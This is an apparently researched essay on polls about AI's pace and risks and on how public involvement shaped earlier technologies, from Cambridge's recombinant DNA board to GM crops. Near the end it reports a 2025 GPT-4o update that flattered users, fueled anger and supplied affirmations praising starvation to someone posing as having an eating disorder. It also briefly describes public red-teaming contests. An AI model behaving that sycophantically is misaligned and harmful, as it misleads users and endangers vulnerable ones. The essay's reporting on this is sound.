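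Later researchers softened this. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which a person with steady views might read differently each time. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have several half-formed and conflicting considerations about an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind. On that view, a poll answer is a sample of what someone thinks, and both the news and the question's wording affect which considerations are sampled.

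Some people will also give pollsters an opinion on a policy that doesn't exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act," and about a third took a position on it.

But random answers can't explain the AI results. In 2026, four pollsters asked about the pace of AI: Fox News in January, the Pew Research Center in February (in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)), YouGov (2026) at the end of May, and AP-NORC in the autumn.

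| Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Someone who picks at random among three answers says "too slow" a third of the time. If 8% of people gave that answer in the AP-NORC poll, at most 24% could have picked at random, even if nobody sincerely thought AI was too slow. The maximum is lower in the other polls.

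This rules out random answers, but not answers that come from a shared mood. Someone who has never thought about the speed of AI, but has a vague sense that things are getting out of hand, will say "too fast" every time. Steady national totals also don't prove that individuals' answers are steady, because people who change their answers in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Repeating Converse's test would require asking the same people again.

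A large group appears to be uncommitted. In the American part of the Politico poll, 22% did not know whether to pause or continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). That figure was only 16% among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13% among those who had voted for Kamala Harris. If about two in five respondents had voted for neither, roughly a third of that group would have answered that they did not know.

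### Pause, slow or stop

Support for restraint falls as the restraint gets harsher, but the alternative offered to respondents also changes. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a choice between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

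| Choice | Alternative | Result in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Careful approach (2025) | Rapid advancement | about 80% to 20% |
| Slow down (2023) | Speed up | 72% to 8% |
| Pause, since AI is good enough (2026) | Continue, for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Stop completely (2026) | Several others | "very few" |

The 72% who favour slowing down and the 48% who favour pausing shouldn't be read as points on one scale. The Politico question had no middle option, so some people who chose the pause may have wanted a slower pace, as CBS's respondents did. It also gave a reason for pausing, that today's AI is good enough. Someone who disagrees with that, but wants a pause because the next version might be dangerous, could only choose the pause by endorsing a reason they reject. Unlike "stop", "pause" also suggests that work will resume.

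"Careful" is the least informative of these words, because almost nobody favours carelessness. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to racing ahead in a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute. But the careful option was hard to reject, because it included preventing the release of tools that terrorists could use.

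A better survey design lets respondents choose among several speeds of AI development. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 voters that offered four options: pause, slow, maintain or accelerate. Respondents who wanted slower development could say so without choosing a pause.

Questions about extinction have the same problem. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans called the risk of AI destroying humanity at least moderate, which supported headlines that most people see a real risk. But 26% chose "moderate", which could mean almost any probability. Without them, the figure is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. In 2023 YouGov changed its question to list AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if people had not called an AI catastrophe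 impossible. It did not want to make anyone assume that such a catastrophe was possible, or to influence the answers by first asking about a pause.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. These results are evidence against the long-standing criticism that focusing on extinction distracts people from harms AI already does.

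This is good evidence against the distraction theory as a claim about how people think. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes more generally that people who worry about one aspect of AI tend to worry about others. CBS's respondents fit this pattern, since those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

The experiments provide less evidence about institutions. A participant can tick "very concerned" twice, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose what to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is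 also little exposure compared with years of news.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

A politician who knows which side people take on AI still doesn't know whether they will vote based on it. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), though it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The survey used a method called maxdiff, in which people pick the most important issue from each of a series of short lists, so they can't call everything important.

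In one poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were barely more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the poll, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, about 2% did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and 5 or 6% of everyone else.

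Perhaps many of them did not believe it in a way that would lead them to act, or they believed it but thought they could do nothing about it. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch told the Associated Press.

By October, 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just above the size of government and the environment, while the economy led with 84%. The gap between this 44% and Jain's 6% is mostly due to the question, because Pew let people call as many issues very important as they liked, and the average voter did so for about eight. AI's importance had almost certainly grown since the spring as well, given the trend that Blue Rose Research saw.

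### The parties drift apart

In 2024 the AI Policy Institute found no difference between the parties on caution. At the end of May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll that autumn, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". The gap had apparently grown from five points to roughly 25, although the two pollsters asked different questions, so the exact change is uncertain.

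Answers to questions about catastrophe may show the same shift. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll from around the start of March, 58% of Republicans were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. In October's ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats.

The strongest evidence comes from Rutgers researchers, who asked the same question twice. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%, while the national figure had barely changed. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people's answers may partly have reflected how they felt about whoever was in power. Trump later called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gave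 Republicans another reason to dismiss them.

Yet the two parties wanted much the same policy. In that Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation over minimal regulation to promote innovation. Navigator Research found that spring that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The gap was wider among likely voters in Georgia in October, when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked whether the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, and 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said it should. Trump had just signed a self-policing accord with the companies, so some Republicans may have taken the question to be about him.

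The public doesn't yet clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither. But in Pew's October poll, 54% of Democratic voters and only 34% of Republican voters said AI was very important to their vote. That gives Democratic candidates more reason to take up the issue, which could widen the gap between the two parties' voters.

### Which preferences could guide policy?

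A preference is a better guide if it holds up when the question is reworded, lasts for more than a few weeks of news, and is shared by both parties. The wish for more regulation does well on all three. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked twice in 2026 whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said "too little", the same as in the spring (*Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points over about the same period, so people's views could change. In May, when Fox News (2026) made voters choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, even 77% of Republicans chose protection.

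Most people also want to know when they are dealing with AI, and want a person to make the final decision. About three-quarters of Rutgers respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Fewer than one in 10 would let AI alone decide on hiring, loans or parole.

People agree less about who should act. In December 2025, 28% of voters said the industry itself should oversee AI, 26% said state governments and 24% said Congress. In May, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its rules with other countries, with six in 10 Democrats on one side and six in 10 Republicans on the other. That split is a serious problem for AI safety because many plans for limiting frontier AI depend on an agreement between countries.

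Views on the race with China are even less firm. Most of CBS's respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but fewer than half of AP-NORC's called competing with China highly important. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the countries Politico polled, most people would accept falling behind if it meant a safer approach. But nearly half of Trump's voters wanted the United States to keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

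So a government that required safety testing and disclosure could fairly claim to be doing what most people want. If it halted frontier development, it could cite a plurality in one poll, but many of those respondents might have accepted a weaker measure. It would also have to find out what they thought of a halt after hearing the downsides.

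## Did public involvement help or hinder the control of earlier technologies?

Unlike polls, earlier disputes over technology show what happened when people acted on their views. Laypeople have sometimes improved safety rules or medical trials. Public opposition has also probably led to deaths, though the number is disputed. Some of the best-known campaigns were only partly about safety.

### A citizen board for genetic engineering

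Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria. After scientists discussed its dangers at Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 for the researchers it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the historian Robin Scheffler recounts that Harvard used a local paper's classified section to advertise a public meeting about the building, without mentioning recombinant DNA.

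The plan became a scandal when another newspaper put it on the cover. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory (Cambridge Day, 2026). The city council asked for a review board and imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, which was later extended to about six months.

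The city manager, James Sullivan, chose nine residents from different walks of life for the board. In the letter setting it up (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against appointing biologists because the dispute had begun among them, and he thought it would be hard to find any without a settled view.

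Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the members of the Cambridge panel, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a specialist in infectious diseases. The health commissioner chaired the panel at first but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. None of the members had done research in biology. But they weren't a random sample of Cambridge residents, and a jury drawn by lot would probably have included fewer doctors.

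*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members had to find out what each reassurance was based on, which didn't require learning to splice genes. One of them, the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, recalled that supporters of the research often argued from analogy or extrapolated from very little data. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory, a doubt that a nurse or an engineer can raise as well as a biologist can.

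Krimsky had ties to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had criticised the research, and so did Park and Thacher's magazine. Their praise for the board was therefore not impartial. However, The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologists Matthew Meselson and George Wald, who disagreed about the research, were both impressed.

The board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council put most of its proposals into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) included these requirements:

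- P3 experiments had to use organisms that the NIH had certified as unlikely to spread outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to monitor their workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee should include someone from the community, and a new city committee would oversee them all.
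- Nobody could do P4 research, the most hazardous kind, in Cambridge.

Vellucci had tried to ban the research completely. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance too, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

It is hard to say whether any of this made people safer. Cambridge Day notes that no known public health crisis has resulted from recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. That includes places with looser rules, so it doesn't show that Cambridge's stricter rules prevented any harm. The rules did hinder some researchers. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was finished.

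The clearer benefit was that public involvement ended the argument in Cambridge. In 1980, an executive at the biotechnology firm Biogen, which was looking for an American site, favoured Cambridge despite its strict rules because the city, unlike neighbouring towns, had already been through the argument. Biogen's inquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed the ordinance, and the firm helped to revive it. A competitor, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no such rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the laboratory, the aldermen refused a permit, and the firm left.

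Feldman and Lowe (2008) also argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance anchored the industry in Cambridge. Biogen wanted to be there mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules alone can't explain the boom. But they didn't prevent it, since about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city.

### Patients who learned trial design

AIDS activists in the 1980s wanted to loosen safety rules. People were dying with no effective treatment, and activists argued that patients had a right to risk taking unproven drugs. They first targeted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. By the late 1980s they had turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, because faster approval was of little use if there were few drugs to approve.

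Protests got AIDS activists attention. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and as many at the NIH two years later. But protests were a poor way to criticise the design of a clinical trial. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) described how a small group within the movement learned to criticise trial designs. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. A virologist told Epstein that Harrington's first talk was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington later became an important contributor.

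One of the activists' best arguments was that strict entry rules, meant to keep trial data "clean", made the data less reliable. Researchers often excluded patients who had taken other medicines, so that any improvement would be due to the drug on trial. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried another treatment. Activists pointed out that desperate patients responded to the rules by lying to get in, or by secretly taking other drugs once they were in.

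Suppose that 20% of untreated patients would die during a trial and that the drug cuts this to 10%. If one in five patients on placebo secretly takes the drug, deaths in their group fall to 18%, and the apparent benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to eight. The researchers then need about 50% more patients to detect it. A rule that made patients less likely to cheat could therefore improve the science as well as being kinder to patients.

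Activists also argued that trials should include more women, drug users and members of minorities, partly for fairness and partly so that the results would apply to more of the people who would take the drug. According to Joubert's summary of Epstein's article, the activists gained seats on FDA and NIH advisory committees, new procedures for regulating drugs and trials, and a definition of AIDS that reflected conditions affecting women.

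Besides their knowledge, AIDS activists had power because they could gather angry crowds outside an agency and because researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the instructions. The leading activists also had unusual advantages, as most were white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later told Epstein that she had represented activists rather than people with AIDS. Some activists became more cautious as they learned more. In 1994, members of the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of the protest group ACT UP, urged the FDA to demand a large trial before approving the drug saquinavir, which angered other activists who wanted the drug sooner.

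### Farmers who knew their sheep

In the Cumbrian fells of northern England, sheep farmers already had expertise, but the scientists ignored it. Rain deposited radioactive caesium on upland Britain after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and on 20 June the government stopped farmers in the worst-affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Figures in Nisbet (2026), *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, add up to nearly 9,800 affected farms and more than four million sheep across the country.

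The government said the ban would last three weeks. Lambs excrete half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Early samples had 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000, so lambs at that level should have passed within about a week. Three weeks should have been enough for any lamb below roughly 3,400. But the level falls this fast only if the lambs stop eating caesium. Scientists had studied clay soils, which bind caesium. Upland soils are mostly acidic and peaty, so the caesium passed from the soil into the grass and back into the sheep. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

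The sociologist Brian Wynne's 1992 study *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, based on interviews with the farmers, describes an experiment that went wrong for a simpler reason. Scientists spread the mineral bentonite on the ground, hoping it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep on treated and untreated plots to compare them. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

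The farmers' knowledge had limits too. Listening to them would have saved an experiment and produced more workable advice, but it probably would not have shortened the ban much, because nothing in Wynne's account suggests that they could have corrected the scientists' mistake about soil chemistry. They acted as much to protect their livelihoods as to make food safer. They had also learned to distrust official reassurance after years of secrecy about the nearby Sellafield nuclear site.

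The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later argued that the farmers were uncredentialed experts on sheep and fells rather than members of "the public". On this view, the case gives scientists a reason to listen to people with relevant knowledge, but not to the public in general.

Relations improved when farmers took a larger part in the work. They helped teams measure radiation in the sheep, and the two groups discussed the results. Farmers came to trust local scientists who were open about uncertainty, though never the ministry in London. In 2010, farmers, officials and independent scientists met at a workshop to discuss evidence that consumers faced very little risk. The workshop helped prepare for the end of the restrictions.

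### Nuclear power and what replaced it

Opponents of nuclear power in Germany acted out of concern for safety, but they may have made people less safe. Their movement took shape in the 1970s, when farmers, students and other local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. The movement helped give rise to the Green Party, and in 2000 a government that included the Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, amid large protests and just before an important state election. emLab's *Out of phase* says roughly half of Germany's nuclear capacity closed that year. The last three reactors closed in 2023.

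Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Even with generous assumptions about the accidents avoided, the benefits of the closures were smaller than that. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from an earlier version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), which estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* attributed $8.7 billion of that to the extra pollution, or roughly $8 million for each death. Since the published total is lower, 1,100 may well be too high.

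Germany can fairly be criticized for not closing its coal plants first, since coal caused the deaths. But the 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power was still a mistake, because coal was the main replacement available. The mistake had little to do with ignorance of reactors, since even an excellent account of how a meltdown happens would not have told people how many die from coal smoke. The 2019 version of the study noted that the public understands little about the harm from local air pollution, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

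Protest is harder to blame for the decline of nuclear power elsewhere. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they were already placing very few new orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to 3% or less, so doubling would take at least 23 years and utilities needed far fewer new plants. Interest rates also rose, which added to the already high cost of building reactors.

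The effects of regulation and protest are difficult to separate from those of cost because both can cause delay, which is expensive. If a utility has borrowed and spent $2 billion on an unfinished plant at 10% interest, each year of delay adds $200 million. Opponents went to court, regulators changed requirements during construction, and some builders managed their projects badly. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed 72% of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Rule changes can add to those expenses, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to regulation.

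In a few places, opposition clearly decided the outcome. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, because local authorities refused to take part in an evacuation plan. But France built dozens of reactors despite large protests. It had a state-owned utility and a central government that gave opponents few ways to intervene. Its costs also rose, though much less than America's. So protest seems to have mattered most where opponents had legal or political means of stopping a project, and where the economics were already poor.

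### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe when people had reason to doubt official promises about food. British ministers had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, until the government admitted in 1996 that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected humans. Nisbet reports that 178 people died. The first large shipments of American GM soya arrived that autumn. People did not need to know any genetics to distrust official promises, and many knew little about the new technology. In a 2002 European survey, only about a third correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes have no genes while GM tomatoes do.

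Environmental groups, organic farmers and consumer organisations led the opposition to GM crops, and supermarkets removed GM products from their shelves. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, in effect a moratorium. People were concerned about safety, but they also objected to corporate control of seeds and to the idea of tampering with nature, and they saw little benefit to themselves in crops that were easier for farmers to spray.

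In 2003 the British government held a national debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?". Its organisers held or encouraged several hundred public meetings in about six weeks and collected some 37,000 feedback forms. Of the people who filled in the forms, 54% said they never wanted GM crops grown in the country. But people who fill in such forms tend to care about the subject already, and strong opposition was much less common in the general population than the forms suggested. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reported a separate survey of the general public in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it.

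The organisers also convened ten small discussion groups, whose members had not come forward on their own. The groups met twice, with two weeks in between for members to learn about the subject. Members became more aware of possible benefits but, on the whole, more worried about the risks. This suggests that self-selection and a lack of prior thought about the subject did not fully explain the worry.

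The debate was poorly timed because it ended in July, before the results of large government field trials came out in October. The trials showed that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape supported fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields because of the herbicides farmers used on them, while fields of GM maize supported more. In March 2004 the government ruled out growing the beet and rape but approved the maize with conditions. The manufacturer then withdrew the maize. The trials appear to have influenced which crops the government approved more than the debate did, though the debate probably made ministers more cautious.

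The most serious accusation against opponents of genetically modified crops is that they delayed golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors published their first version in 2000. Protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, and the country did not approve golden rice for cultivation until 2021. A court there revoked the approval in 2024, after Greenpeace and a farmers' network brought a case.

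In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing golden rice had cost India at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade. This assumes that the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was not ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders had trouble producing plants that also yielded well, so activists could not have been delaying a finished product for most of that time. Vitamin supplements had also reduced vitamin A deficiency in some countries. Opposition and the regulation it encouraged probably caused some harm, especially in the later years, but nobody can fairly attribute every death from the deficiency since 2000 to them.

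European shoppers could refuse GM food and lose almost nothing. The people who stood to gain most from golden rice lived elsewhere and had little say in Europe's decisions.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze was a mass movement with one simple demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way each could verify. Supporters did not need technical knowledge of weapons to understand the proposal. Local groups, churches and town meetings took it up. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and by the end of the year voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums had backed a freeze.

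The participants were clearly motivated by safety, but the simple demand for a nuclear freeze hid a disagreement. Many supporters wanted a freeze only if both sides kept to it, and in polls, support fell sharply when people were asked to suppose that the Soviets could cheat undetected. Critics also said a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages and remove the incentive to negotiate cuts.

President Ronald Reagan never agreed to a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. Yet his administration opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, earlier than many had expected, and his language later softened. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

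The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or the American build-up that the movement had opposed. The movement more plausibly influenced the talks of 1982, because the administration had a domestic reason to look willing to negotiate. By 1987 the campaign had faded, and Gorbachev had made concessions that no American campaign could have obtained by itself. The freeze campaign may also have encouraged missile defense, which its supporters disliked. Some historians think Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983 partly to offer voters another escape from nuclear war. Disagreement over the shield then blocked a larger deal at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

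### When did involvement help?

In these cases, whether the public helped or did harm depended less on how much people knew than on whether their knowledge fitted the question. Vellucci's talk of Frankenstein led to a sensible ordinance, while some of Germany's protesters knew a lot about radiation. The farmers were right about fences and the AIDS activists were right about why patients cheated, but neither group was trying to answer every question about radiation or virology.

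Considering the consequences of refusing a technology also helped. People with AIDS could hardly forget them, since they would suffer from the lack of a drug as well as from a bad one. Germans could easily picture a nuclear accident, but deaths from coal were scattered and visible mainly in statistics. A public process can correct for this by requiring someone to present the consequences of refusal, but "GM Nation?" could not even provide the main field results in time.

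The Cambridge board could also give conditional approval. It had time to work out the conditions, the council was willing to adopt them, and the city could revise its rules when companies arrived. By contrast, a closed reactor is hard to reopen. People voting for or against a freeze can't specify which inspections would be good enough, though without the pressure of such votes there might have been no negotiations to work that out.

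A few famous cases cannot show how often public involvement works. Scholars like Epstein and Wynne picked episodes in which laypeople had something to teach the experts, while critics of environmentalism pick golden rice as an example of harmful opposition. Researchers have not written about the many consultations that changed nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

One difference is that AI changes faster. Cambridge stopped some research for about six months while nine people learned about it. An AI company can release more than one frontier model in that time, so a board that examined a single model might report on one the company had already replaced. It would do better to examine the rules for testing and release, which change more slowly. Even then, AI companies in a race may not wait for the board to finish, as Cambridge's scientists were willing to do.

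The catastrophic risks of AI are also less local. Cambridge claimed authority over Harvard's laboratory because leaking organisms would reach its residents first, perhaps through the sewers. No city has such a claim over a global catastrophe, and strict rules in one place would offer little protection against a system built in another. Biogen put up with Cambridge's rules because it wanted to be near two universities, but a company can train a model far from its researchers.

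AIDS activists had leverage that AI's critics mostly lack, because a clinical trial cannot proceed without patients, whereas an AI company can lose some of its customers and still train its next model. Nobody has experienced the gravest risks from AI, so the public has no knowledge of them comparable to what the Cumbrian farmers knew about sheep.

The nuclear freeze is a closer parallel to an AI pause in this respect, because both concern a catastrophe that would cross borders and that nobody has lived through. But the freeze involved mainly two governments, and satellites could count many of their missiles. An agreement to pause frontier AI would have to cover private companies in several countries, and inspectors would need to tell a forbidden training run from a data centre's ordinary work.

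## What can people without technical training do in safety work itself?

The Cumbrian farmers could correct scientists about sheep because they worked with sheep every day. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so they are similarly well placed to notice when one starts behaving strangely. In April 2025, users noticed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company withdrew the faulty version within days.

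### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways.

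| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers uneasy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics like suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a few users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

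None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the company's release process. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on malicious use, while sycophancy mainly endangers people who use the model in good faith. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI chose to trust the trial users' ratings over their hunch.

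The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

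OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison thought this was relatively thin. He had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem (Willison, 2025). OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

Users deserve much of the credit, but OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend, and its expert testers had sensed that something was off before the release. The trial users, who were presumably no more expert than anyone else, had missed the problem, probably in part because a compliment seems reasonable to the person who receives it until people post their conversations and find that ChatGPT calls them all brilliant. After the release, people could also deliberately try odd requests, as the user who pretended to have an eating disorder did.

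Users noticed the fault, but OpenAI had to find its cause. The fault was easy to undo because the company still had the previous version. In response to the complaints, OpenAI restored that version and said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings looked good.

### Rating answers

Anyone who clicks a thumbs-up button may already be contributing to a model's training. In one stage of training, a model writes answers to a prompt, and software scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the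 main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan and, to use invented numbers, an honest answer is rated 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one is rated 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If quality counts for only 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.2. The ratings are sincere in both cases, and only the weights change.

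Ratings are most useful when people can check an answer, for instance by cooking a suggested recipe. They are a poor guide to whether a pleasant conversation was good for someone, and some users liked GPT-4o so much that they demanded its return when OpenAI replaced it. Rating single answers also gives people much less influence than having a say in the principles a model follows.

### Attacking models in public

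Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. In 2023, the organisers of DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, let attendees red-team several companies' models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines six red-teaming exercises, and DEF CON's is the only one that an AI company didn't run.

Security firms have since held similar events. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 that drew 504 registrants, 217 of whom took part. About 98% of the active players completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. People who sign up for these contests probably know more about computer security than most, so the drop-off would surely be steeper among the general public.

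Still, some of this work takes more ingenuity than technical knowledge. After testing more than 100 of Microsoft's AI products, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues concluded in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that nobody needs to compute gradients, the mathematics used to train a model, to break one. They also called the human element of the work crucial. But many people finding the same trick reveal only one weakness, so outsiders add most when they try things that a company's engineers would not think of, often by drawing on another job or language.

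### Knowledge of a trade or a place

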